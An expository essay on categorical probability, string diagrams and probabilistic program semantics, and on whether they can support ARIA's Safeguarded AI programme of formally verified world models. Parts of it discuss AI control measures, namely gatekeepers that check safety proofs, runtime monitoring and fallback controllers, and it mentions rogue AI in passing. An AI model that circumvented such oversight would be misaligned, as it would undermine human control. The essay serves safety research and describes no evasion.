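# Can categorical probability support verified world models at scale?

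## Probabilistic models built from parts

Categorical probability is a branch of mathematics that treats random processes as components with typed inputs and outputs. Components can connect end to end, with the output of one becoming the input of the next, or sit side by side. The rules for joining them come from category theory, the general study of how things compose. Category theorists started the subject, and computer scientists took it up to define the meaning of programs that make random choices.

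To support verified world models at scale, a modelling language of this kind must let people describe a large real system, such as a power grid or a cooling plant under AI control, precisely enough to prove a safety claim about it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is betting that this is possible, and *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's statement of aims for the agency's programme of that name, gives "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the basis. Sceptics answer that exact probability calculations become unmanageably large as models grow, and that existing statistical software already handles the practical tasks.

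### World models and specifications

The terms used here come from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should supply a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The *world model* formally describes how a system and its surroundings can behave. The *specification* formally states which behaviour is acceptable, for instance that the probability of some harm must stay below one in a million. The *verifier* is whatever produces the evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

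Verifying safety requires a world model because software on its own has only inputs and outputs, and harm usually comes from what those outputs cause. Without a model of the surroundings, one can prove that a controller never sends a certain command, but not that the command would have hurt anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification; a model of a cooling plant, for example, can omit financial markets.

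In machine learning, "world model" usually refers more loosely to an internal representation that a system learns from data and uses to predict what comes next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, a research goal that would combine the two senses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities, and describes them as "challenging to construct".

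### Kernels

The basic component is the *kernel*, a map that gives, for each input, a measure over outputs. Usually the measure is a probability distribution, and then it helps to think of a kernel as a function with noise in it. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, uses the weather as a toy example. After a good day, the next day is good with probability 0.8. After a bad day, it is good with probability 0.4. When the inputs and outputs form finite sets, a kernel is just a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each output:

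| Today | Good tomorrow | Bad tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A Markov kernel between finite sets is a matrix with no negative entries whose rows each sum to 1. We write $f(y|x)$ for the entry in row $x$ and column $y$. A probability distribution is a kernel with a single row, since it has no input to depend on. An ordinary function is a kernel whose rows each contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, considers this more economical because distributions and random variables become two cases of one notion.

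To run a kernel $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ and then a kernel $g$ from $Y$ to $Z$, sum over the value in the middle:

$$(g \circ f)(z|x) = \sum_y g(z|y)\, f(y|x)$$

The probability of getting from $x$ to $z$ in two steps is the probability of getting from $x$ to $y$ times the probability of getting from $y$ to $z$, summed over every intermediate value $y$. This is matrix multiplication. The probability of good weather two days after a good day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and two days after a bad day it is 0.56.

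The formula assumes that today's weather affects the day after tomorrow's only through tomorrow's, because the kernel $g$ receives only $y$. Real weather doesn't behave this way, so a more accurate model has to pass more information from one day to the next, such as the air pressure. Including this information makes the sets $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ larger.

Parallel composition places two kernels side by side:

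$$(f \otimes g)(x, y|a, b) = f(x|a)\, g(y|b)$$

The probabilities multiply, so the two processes draw their randomness independently. If two distant cities both follow the toy weather model and both have a good day today, the probability that both have a good day tomorrow is 0.64. Any dependence between processes that run side by side must come from their inputs.

Two processes can share an input if the *copy* kernel duplicates it first. This kernel takes $x$ and returns the pair $(x, x)$ with certainty. The *discard* kernel takes $x$ and returns nothing. When a process has two outputs, discarding one is equivalent to summing the joint distribution over that output's values, which statisticians call marginalising.

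*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024) explains that flipping one coin and using the result in two places differs from flipping two coins. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, flipping it once and copying the result gives two heads with probability $p$. Copying the instruction to flip produces two separate flips, which both land heads with probability $p^2$. These probabilities are equal only when $p$ is 0 or 1, meaning the flip isn't random. Fritz uses this comparison to define a *deterministic* process as one for which copying the input and running the process on each copy is equivalent to running it once and copying the output.

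### String diagrams and Markov categories

A *string diagram* is a drawing of a composite process in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry values. Sequential composition connects one box's output wire to another's input wire. Parallel composition puts boxes side by side with no wire between them. A dot where a wire splits in two means the value is copied, and a wire that stops means the value is discarded.

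Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) stress in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that string diagrams are a formal syntax, like that of a programming language, as well as pictures. Every diagram is built from a stock of elementary boxes by repeatedly applying the two kinds of composition. We can therefore define a *semantics*, the rule that assigns each diagram the mathematical object it stands for, by specifying what each elementary box means and what each kind of composition does. With kernels, each box stands for a matrix, and the two formulas above define how to combine the matrices. Such a semantics is *compositional* because the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts.

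Piedeleu and Zanasi also give an example directly relevant to probability. In ordinary algebra, $f(g(x), g(x), y)$ can mean either computing $g(x)$ once and duplicating the answer, or duplicating $x$ and computing $g$ twice. The two procedures have different string diagrams. In the example, $g$ is an ordinary function that gives the same answer each time, so the diagrams differ only in how much computation they describe. If $g$ is random, they represent different distributions.

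Informally, a *Markov category* is any collection of processes that have typed inputs and outputs and compose in sequence and in parallel, with a copy and a discard operation for every type. These operations obey laws such as that copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing, and that the order of two copies doesn't matter. Running a process and then discarding its output must also be the same as discarding its input. For finite kernels, this means that each row sums to 1, so the process always produces something. The definition omits the law that copying a process's output is the same as copying its input and running the process separately on each copy, because that law would make every process deterministic.

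Following earlier work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs, Fritz named these structures Markov categories and proved versions of several classical theorems of statistics from the axioms alone, so the proofs hold in every Markov category. Finite kernels form one, and so do kernels on continuous spaces. Another has no probabilities, and its processes assign to each input a nonempty set of possible outputs. This one is relevant to safety because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by the set of things people might do, without claiming to know how likely each is.

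Fritz compares working directly with measure theory, the usual foundation of probability, to programming in machine code, and offers Markov categories as the higher-level language. The comparison seems fair, but a higher-level language makes programs easier to write and reason about without making the computer faster. For Fritz, the drawings are a convenient notation, and the generality comes from the axioms.

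### Two pumps and one power supply

This example shows why it matters where a wire splits. A plant has a main pump to keep water flowing and a backup in case the main pump stops. A power outage, which has probability 0.02, disables both. When there is power, the main pump fails with probability 0.01 and the backup starts with probability 0.95, independently of each other. We want to find the probability that no water flows.

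Each pump is a kernel that takes the state of the power supply as its input:

| Power supply | Main pump stopped | Main pump running | Backup stopped | Backup running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

There are two ways to wire them up. In both, the last box is deterministic and outputs "no flow" exactly when both pumps have stopped.

```
One outage variable, copied to both pumps:

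              +--> [ main pump ] --+
[ outage ] --*                     +--> [ flow? ] -->
              +--> [ backup    ] --+


A separate outage variable for each pump:

[ outage ] ------> [ main pump ] --+
                                   +--> [ flow? ] -->
[ outage ] ------> [ backup    ] --+
```

The upper diagram matches the plant. Its value is a sum over the two states of the power supply. An outage contributes 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.02, and normal power contributes 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00049, so the probability of no flow is 0.02049.

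In the lower diagram, each pump samples its own outage. The main pump stops with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298 and the backup with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. Because the two samples are independent, the probability that both pumps stop is the product, about 0.0021, which is about a tenth of the correct value.

Both diagrams give each pump, taken alone, the same failure probability, so an engineer who checked the lower model against each pump's service records separately would find no error. Suppose the specification requires the probability of no flow to stay below 0.01. The plant's actual probability is twice that limit, but in the lower model it is well below the limit, so even a flawless verifier using that model would approve the plant.

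The example also shows what conditioning does. *Conditioning* means updating a distribution on the information that an observation took a certain value, and in the finite case it is a ratio. If $\psi(x, y)$ is the joint probability of $x$ and $y$, then

$$\psi(y|x) = \frac{\psi(x, y)}{\psi(x)}$$

whenever $\psi(x)$ is greater than zero. Say an operator sees that the main pump has stopped. In the correct model the probability that the backup is down as well is 0.02049 / 0.0298, or about 0.69, because the stopped pump is strong evidence of an outage. In the model with separate outages the figure remains 0.069. An operator who trusted it would expect the backup to work 93 times in 100, when the real figure is 31.

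The ratio is undefined when the observation has probability zero, as it would if a sensor reported the main pump running during an outage. Fritz allows the conditional distribution to take any value there. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, prefer to leave the update undefined, because they think evidence that contradicts the model should not produce an answer. They also see a deeper difficulty in dividing by $\psi(x)$, which rescales a whole distribution at once and so fits badly with building models from parts.

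Getting the pumps right did not require category theory. Anyone who writes out the full joint probability, using the same symbol for the outage both times, gets 0.02049, and Fritz notes that reusing a symbol in ordinary notation does the same job as copying a wire. Reliability engineers are also familiar with the mistake of treating failures with a shared cause as independent. They draw fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure, and the quick way to evaluate one is to multiply probabilities from the bottom up. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) explains that this works only when no two branches share a component, since otherwise the probabilities are no longer independent. String diagrams add a picture that is also the formal expression, so software can compute from the same drawing that a reviewer inspected.

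A diagram can still show only the dependencies that its makers know about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its analysts to allow for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant components. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) counts 341 such events from 1989 through 2021, and warns that emergency diesel generators of different designs probably still share an environment and a maintenance routine. In 1998 the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant, even though designers use two kinds of drive to avoid a shared weakness. Because data on links between different designs are so sparse, the handbook advises analysts to treat them as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly. An analyst drawing a diagram might therefore suspect that a wire belongs between two components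 but have no numbers to put on it. Good notation helps a reviewer ask whether two pumps share a power supply, but it would not have revealed the packing problem.

### Expression, checking and scale

People who argue about whether this approach works often run together three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One claim is that the language can express the systems that matter. The pumps are easy to express because two-valued variables and small matrices suffice. A real plant has temperatures, pressures, software and perhaps a neural network as controller, so finite tables aren't enough. To support such a claim, mathematicians define a larger class of models and prove that composition, copying and discarding still behave as they should.

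A model can have a definite meaning even when nobody has a method for proving that a probability in it lies below a given bound. Some groundwork for such proofs exists in Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, where a computer checks every step. Mathlib includes Degenne's definitions of kernels, of sequential and parallel composition, and of copying and discarding. The work on kernels runs to around 10,000 lines. It shows that general theorems about kernels can be made fully rigorous, but proving a theorem about a particular plant would take considerable further work. Formalizing also requires details that are hidden in diagrams. Mathematicians working on paper don't distinguish a pair $(a, b)$ followed by $c$ from $a$ followed by a pair $(b, c)$, but these have different types in Lean, and Degenne reports that even stating that one form of composition is associative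 becomes cumbersome.

Any such check is also relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a specification that provably holds in the model should hold in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

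The claim about scale is that expression and checking both still work for systems of realistic size. Ammann divides the topic a little differently, using *scope* for the kinds of system that one can model and verify, and *scale* for how close verified work gets to deployment, from toy examples up to codebases that people maintain and attack. For a modelling language, the obstacle between those two ends is the size of the joint distribution. A diagram with fifty two-valued components fits on a large sheet of paper, but the joint distribution over them has $2^{50}$ entries, or about $10^{15}$. A compositional semantics guarantees that the diagram determines every entry, but not that anyone can compute the few that matter without going through the rest. Sometimes the wiring allows a short cut, as with the pumps, where the sum had only two terms. In general there may be none, because computing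 the failure probability of a fault tree exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case. Conditioning has the same problem, because the denominator of the ratio is a sum over all possible values of the unobserved components.

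## What the Safeguarded AI programme wants from a modelling language

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, which funds research that it thinks unlikely to happen otherwise. The programme started with theory in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. In its April 2024 call for proposals, ARIA explained that most of the programme depended on whether researchers could make progress on the modelling language. The call also has the fullest list of what the language should do, although ARIA presented it as a wish list and didn't expect any one applicant to address all of it.

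### The 2024 wish list

ARIA wanted the language to represent "many, if not all" of a long list of systems. The list includes Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places, used to model queues and chemical reactions), stochastic differential equations (for quantities that change continuously under random disturbance), games with several players, Bayesian networks, and hybrid systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It also includes programs that make random choices, and ARIA counts large language models among these because they draw each new piece of text from a distribution that depends on the text so far.

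The programme wants all this in a single language partly because the systems affect each other. Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme gives the example of a lockdown, which changes the demand on a power grid. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer would normally build separate models in separate notations, and neither model would contain the link.

The call lists three ways of joining models. One model's output can set another's parameters, which is how kernels compose. A system can switch between modes, such as normal running and emergency shutdown, with a different model for each. Two systems can also run at the same time with values that must match at a shared boundary, as the models of two regional grids must give the same power flow through the line between them. Kernels are a poor fit for the power line because both grids affect its flow, so it isn't the output of one and the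 input of the other.

ARIA also wanted models to combine three kinds of uncertainty: *stochasticity*, where the probabilities are known; *nondeterminism*, where the model lists the possible outcomes but gives them no probabilities; and *partiality*, where a process may never produce an answer. The call suggests combining the first two with *credal sets*, which are convex sets of probability distributions. A safety claim then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

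This combination is harder than it sounds. Suppose a fair coin decides which of a plant's two pumps gets power, and a technician shuts the valve on one of them. The model gives no probabilities for the technician's choice. If the technician chooses before the coin lands, the probability that the powered pump has the shut valve is 1/2 whatever the choice. If the coin lands first and the technician can react to it, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A string diagram would show the coin and the technician as two boxes side by side with no wire between them, and in a Markov category the order of two such boxes can't matter. Under the usual rule for composing credal sets, the order does matter, because a later choice may depend on anything that came earlier, even if no wire connects them.

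According to Dalrymple's thesis, participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, called this problem "very inconvenient for probabilistic programming" and asked whether naming each unknown choice would fix it. Partiality is also a problem, because a Markov category requires discarding a process's output to be the same as discarding its input, and this fails if the process may not produce an output. So Markov categories as Fritz defined them are a starting point for ARIA's language but can't be the whole of it.

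The programme also wants the language to handle a neural network with $10^8$ parameters without treating it as a black box, so that a proof can use the network's internal structure. The language should support version control, as software projects do, and a small change to one component should require only small changes to the whole model and to the proofs about it. It should also let users state when one model is a safe simplification of another, or approximates it to within a known distance.

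The call is much less demanding about computing with such models. In a passage on describing physical and computational processes succinctly, ARIA writes: "We are more concerned with description length than computational complexity." This is a reasonable order of work, because a model must be stated before anyone can compute with it. But a short description can define a distribution that is infeasible to compute with, which is the sceptics' main complaint. Dalrymple conceded in the original thesis that exact reasoning may be intractable, and proposed using neural networks to approximate it or to guide the search.

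ARIA's favourite comparison is with the relational model, Edgar Codd's 1970 proposal to store data as tables, which became the basis for the database language SQL. A user of SQL describes the data they want, and the software works out how to fetch it. ARIA hopes for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge. The comparison fits the division of labour between user and software, but it makes fast answers seem more likely than they are. The time to answer a fixed relational query grows only polynomially with the size of the tables, but there is no such general guarantee for probability queries.

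### The pivot

The programme originally had three parts: the language and its software, machine learning, and applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would adapt frontier AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could be formally verified.

ARIA dropped this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon provide much of what the non-profit was supposed to build. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went to tooling, meaning the language, the software around it and its user interfaces.

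The applications changed as well. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects finish. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. A 2026 call then invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. As of August, ARIA had not announced the winners.

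Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. The first plan aimed for an international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks a proof of safety before letting an AI's output take effect. By May 2026, ARIA thought such an agreement was less likely to come in time and turned to making society more resilient.

The pivot makes the programme a weaker test of categorical probability. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. This would be useful and good evidence that AI can write proofs about software, but a firewall's specification is mostly about which messages get through, so someone could verify one without using probability distributions. Ammann's example of an earlier success is the verified seL4 microkernel (the small core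 of an operating system), which withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a manned helicopter. It didn't need a new theory of random processes either.

### The theory projects

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. The table groups them by the subject their titles suggest and names their leaders.

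| Subject | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, diagrams and models of systems | Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Myers; Rosas; Sobocinski | Kammar; Master and Mihejevs; Zanasi |
| Probabilistic processes and programs | Bonchi; Rajani and Orchard; Staton | Silva; Yoshida |
| Verification, certificates and learning | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Komendantskaya and Atkey | Gogioso; Kosoy |

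The closed projects may not have failed, since the first contracts were to end by September 2025 and teams had to apply again for a second phase. Still, two of them sound central. Kammar's was called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", and Zanasi's was about axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes.

These projects were supposed to contribute to one document, a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages that the rest of the programme could use as a reference. ARIA planned to choose a lead author at the end of the first phase and to finish the document by the end of the second, in September 2026. The document doesn't seem to have appeared. In May 2026 Ammann still described a reference definition as something ARIA aimed to deliver, and in September ARIA still called it the "intended output". For now there are only candidates for parts of an ARIA language to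 evaluate, since no single language has been defined.

### The argument for the bet

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 calls categorical and diagrammatic foundations "our bet". The reasoning behind it comes down to four premises:

1. No existing modelling formalism covers all the systems that need checking.
2. The existing formalisms are all diagrams of some kind, so one language can host them.
3. Models with a common structure can share proofs, so people can reuse verified parts.
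4. AI agents will do most of the work of writing models and proofs.

It's plausible that no existing formalism is enough, because a digital controller moves in discrete steps, the water it pumps moves continuously, and the weather is random. Dalrymple went further and argued that nobody should fix a list of the kinds of things in the world. The argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton warns against building human ideas about the world into AI systems. Dalrymple proposed that ARIA instead build a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can define whatever kinds of things they need. Ordinary differential equations are one example, since the modeller chooses which quantities they describe. However, fewer theorems hold throughout a more general framework. For example, a theorem about all Markov categories applies both to kernels and to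 processes that merely list possible outputs, so it can't use facts specific to probabilities.

Ammann points out that Petri nets, electronic circuits, string diagrams and the syntax trees of computer programs all consist of objects related under specific rules. This is true, but it is a weaker claim than it looks, because many other things fit the same description. A wire in a circuit carries a current, while an arrow in a Petri net shows where tokens go. To connect the two, someone has to define what passes between them and prove that the combination makes sense. At the time of the original thesis, Dalrymple listed how to do this for stochastic hybrid systems as an open question.

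Reusing proofs matters most for scale. Suppose an engineer replaces the backup pump in a large plant. If the old safety proof relied only on the backup starting at least 95% of the time, the engineer has to prove only that about the new pump. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning and practise it without category theory. The hard part is choosing what to assume. For the two pumps with one power supply, a proof that recorded only each pump's failure probability would have been useless, because it left out the shared supply. Category theory might help by giving general conditions under which guarantees combine. In 2023 it was still an open question in the programme whether safety proofs for components could be combined into one for the whole system. Ammann's reading list now includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions, a classical tool for proving that a system settles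 down. Capucci and Myers, who wrote it, both lead theory projects.

The premise about AI labour looks much stronger than it did in 2024. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Proofs suit AI particularly well because a small, trusted program can check them, whether or not the AI that wrote them is reliable.

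World models and specifications have no such checker. A program can confirm that a specification is grammatical, but not that it captures what people meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications are mostly correct in syntax but often wrong in meaning. The studies go back to 2022, and newer AI models may well do better, but someone will still have to notice the remaining errors. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Readable diagrams could help more with that audit than with the proofs.

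### Can anyone write down a faithful model?

Even a perfect modelling language would be useless if nobody could write a true model in it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people normally can't, because proofs are about systems of symbols and not about the world. For example, engineers used the verification tool PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, and it could rule out certain bugs but couldn't guarantee anything about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even flawless code would leave about 80% of the risk.

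The problem is worse in biology, where Dickson thinks proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. Dickson also doubts that AI will help soon enough. It may get good at proving theorems, but the difficulty is in building the models and measuring the state of the world to supply their inputs.

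Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They sort world models into levels, from having none, through a black-box simulator, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Dickson's simulated body belongs near the top of this scale, and most applications wouldn't need it. Dalrymple and colleagues then give three replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model:

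- A model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- If AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

The reply about dangerous plans is the least convincing. An AI could predict the world well even if no one could extract a human-readable model from it. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The point about assumptions is right. Testing has to assume that the test conditions resemble real use, so Dickson's objection can't be a reason to prefer it, but this doesn't show that any particular model is accurate.

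Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) develops the idea of building uncertainty into the model. To support a guarantee, a model must be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. It doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that specifies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature.

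The two pumps illustrate the drawback of this. An analyst who knows how often each pump stops (0.0298 for the main pump, 0.069 for the backup) but nothing about shared causes can still conclude that both stop together with probability at most 0.0298, because that can't happen more often than the main pump stops. The true figure of 0.02049 is within the bound. If the pumps had separate power supplies, the true probability would be about 0.0021, well inside a limit of 0.01, but the analyst couldn't prove that it met the limit. Adding a third pump wouldn't lower the bound either, unless it was more reliable than the main one. A model that assumes nothing about dependence therefore can't account for the benefit of redundancy, which is how engineers usually make things safe.

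The crux is whether models can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove anything useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and declined co-authorship, thinks they can't. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposals for biology would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's response, Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole agenda "vaporware" and complains that its advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when defending its feasibility, but frontier AI in general when explaining why it matters.

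That complaint has some merit. Ammann says the approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but isn't promising for chatbots. Most people's worries about AI are not about supply chains. Ammann answers that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or its users could do, and that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage.

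Proponents can also avoid some of the modelling by proving something easier. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied under the same post that nobody had proposed to prove DNA sequences harmless. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is far more feasible, but the guarantee then depends on the board's list being right. The laboratory's machine must also match the one described in the proof, and Dickson thinks checking this would take continual physical inspection.

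Ammann's other safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if the data stop matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This seems hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring was the only approach it surveyed with demonstrated production use, although its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. Ammann argues that a short horizon can be enough. If the backup controller can always recover from the present state, the proof has to show only that the next couple of steps won't take the system into a state from which the backup can't recover.

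## What a probabilistic program means

A safety proof is a proof about what a model means, and in the two-pump example matrices supplied that meaning. ARIA also wants *probabilistic programs*, which define a probability model in code and leave the system to compute or approximate its consequences. These programs can draw real numbers, weight each run by how well it fits some data, and pass functions as values. Measure theory, the usual mathematics of continuous probability, handles the real numbers, but it needs one modification for the weights and another for the functions.

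### Weighted runs

Staton, in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, introduces the weights with someone who has forgotten what day it is. Ten buses an hour pass on weekdays and three an hour at weekends, and this person counts four in an hour. Written as a program, the problem looks like this:

```
x = sample weekend with probability 2/7
r = 3 if weekend, otherwise 10
observe 4 from poisson(r)
return x
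```

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when buses arrive independently at an average rate $r$. Four buses have probability 0.1680 at the weekend rate and 0.0189 at the weekday rate. To run the program, one can simulate it many times and weight each run by the probability of the observed count. The average weight from weekend runs is then 2/7 × 0.1680 = 0.0480, and from weekday runs 5/7 × 0.0189 = 0.0135. Dividing by the sum, 0.0615, gives a 78% probability that it is the weekend. (Staton's chapter prints the two final percentages the wrong way round.)

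The pair 0.0480 and 0.0135 is an *unnormalised measure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1. Staton treats this measure as the program's meaning and makes dividing by the total a separate command.

A run's weight can exceed 1. If the person instead observes a gap of exactly 15 minutes between buses, almost no simulated run will reproduce it, so the weight has to be a probability density, which is 1.42 at weekends and 0.82 on weekdays. Staton's language also has a `score` command that multiplies a run's weight by any non-negative number, which can make the total weight infinite. For example, a program can draw $t$ from the distribution with density $e^{-t}$ on the positive numbers and then score $e^t$. The two factors cancel, so every interval of positive numbers gets a weight equal to its length.

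We can't divide by an infinite total, so this program is useful only as part of a larger one. If the next line scores $f(t)$, where $f$ is the density of some distribution on the positive numbers, the total is 1 again and the program samples from that distribution. This is importance sampling, a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into weighted samples from another. A semantics that banned infinite measures would leave parts of ordinary programs without meaning.

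### Swapping two lines

When two lines of a program don't use each other's results, their order shouldn't matter. String diagrams depend on this, because two boxes drawn side by side have no order. But for measures in general, the order of the two lines can matter.

Staton's counterexample uses the counting measure on the real numbers, which gives weight 1 to every single number. Let $r$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $s$ come from the counting measure, and ask how much weight falls on the event that $r = s$. If $r$ comes first, exactly one value of $s$ matches it, so the weight is 1. If $s$ comes first, the probability that $r$ hits it exactly is zero, and adding up zeros gives zero. With $[r=s]$ standing for 1 when the two are equal and 0 otherwise,

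$$\int_0^1 \sum_{s} [r=s]\; dr = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \sum_{s} \int_0^1 [r=s]\; dr = 0.$$

Staton fixes this by allowing only s-finite kernels. A kernel is *finite* if a single number bounds its total weight for every input, and *s-finite* if it is the sum of a sequence of finite kernels. The `score` command is not finite, since scores can be arbitrarily large, but it is s-finite because it is the sum of a finite kernel for scores from 0 up to 1, another for scores from 1 up to 2, and so on.

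In 2017 Staton proved that composing s-finite kernels always gives another s-finite kernel, and that independent lines can then swap. The argument for the swap is short. Write the two measures as sums of finite ones, $\mu = \sum_i \mu_i$ and $\nu = \sum_j \nu_j$. For finite measures, the classical Fubini–Tonelli theorem allows either order of integration, and the order of a sum of non-negative numbers never matters, so

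$$\iint f\, d\nu\, d\mu = \sum_{i,j} \iint f\, d\nu_j\, d\mu_i = \sum_{i,j} \iint f\, d\mu_i\, d\nu_j = \iint f\, d\mu\, d\nu.$$

The counting measure on the real numbers isn't s-finite. A finite measure with total weight $M$ can give more than $1/n$ to fewer than $nM$ points, so an s-finite measure gives positive weight to at most countably many points. The counting measure gives weight 1 to every real number, and there are uncountably many of them. Every program in Staton's language denotes an s-finite kernel, so no program can define the counting measure and cause the problem.

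Textbooks usually work with a smaller class, the *σ-finite* measures, whose finite pieces must occupy separate regions. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (Vákár and Ong, 2018) explains that composition can produce measures outside this class. For example, if a program starts with the measure that gives each interval its length and discards the value, the result is a single point with infinite weight. This measure is s-finite because its weight is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, but it isn't σ-finite because a point can't be divided into separate regions of finite weight.

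S-finite kernels don't form a Markov category. If a program runs `score(2)` and discards the result, the weight of 2 remains, but the Markov category laws require it to disappear. Weighting is therefore another feature of ARIA's language that Fritz's axioms don't cover.

### Where to normalise

It would be tidier if every component returned a proper probability distribution. Unfortunately, normalising inside a component can change the answer.

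In the two-pump example, suppose the main pump's component includes the observation that the pump has stopped. The weight for an outage is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, and the weight for normal power is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. Normalising once at the end gives an outage probability of 0.67, and the backup is down with probability 0.69, as before. Suppose instead that the main pump's component normalises its own output before passing it on. It then returns "stopped" with probability 1 whatever the state of the power supply, so the observation no longer raises the probability of an outage. That probability stays at 0.02, and the backup's failure probability falls to 0.069. Giving each pump its own outage produced the same wrong figure, but here the wiring is correct.

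*Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (Di Lavore, Román and Széles, 2025) uses the Monty Hall problem to show that normalised composition is not *associative*, meaning that the result can depend on how the steps are grouped. A contestant picks the middle of three doors, and the host, who never opens the chosen door or the one hiding the prize, opens the left door. The probability that the prize is behind the right door is 2/3 if we normalise once at the end, but 1/2 if we normalise the host's part separately.

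A cleverer definition won't help. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that only one rule of the standard kind, a distributive law, turns distributions with some chance of failure into normalised ones while keeping composition associative. That rule treats any chance of failure as certain failure, so it is useless for conditioning, where an observation normally rules out some runs.

Di Lavore and colleagues regard the two groupings as answers to different questions. Normalising the host's part separately gives the right answer if someone forced the host to open the left door. Likewise, if an engineer had switched the main pump off, the stopped pump would not be evidence of an outage, and 0.069 would be correct. The choice of grouping can therefore express the difference between observing and intervening.

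This is elegant, but it seems risky for a large model with many authors, since moving a line into a subroutine could turn an observation into an intervention. The resulting change in probability may also be too small to notice. In one example, a patient takes a medical test with an unclear result, and the probability of illness is 38.5% or 37.1% depending on how the program's lines are grouped. It would be safer to keep the raw weights until the end and mark interventions explicitly.

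### When the weights are wrong

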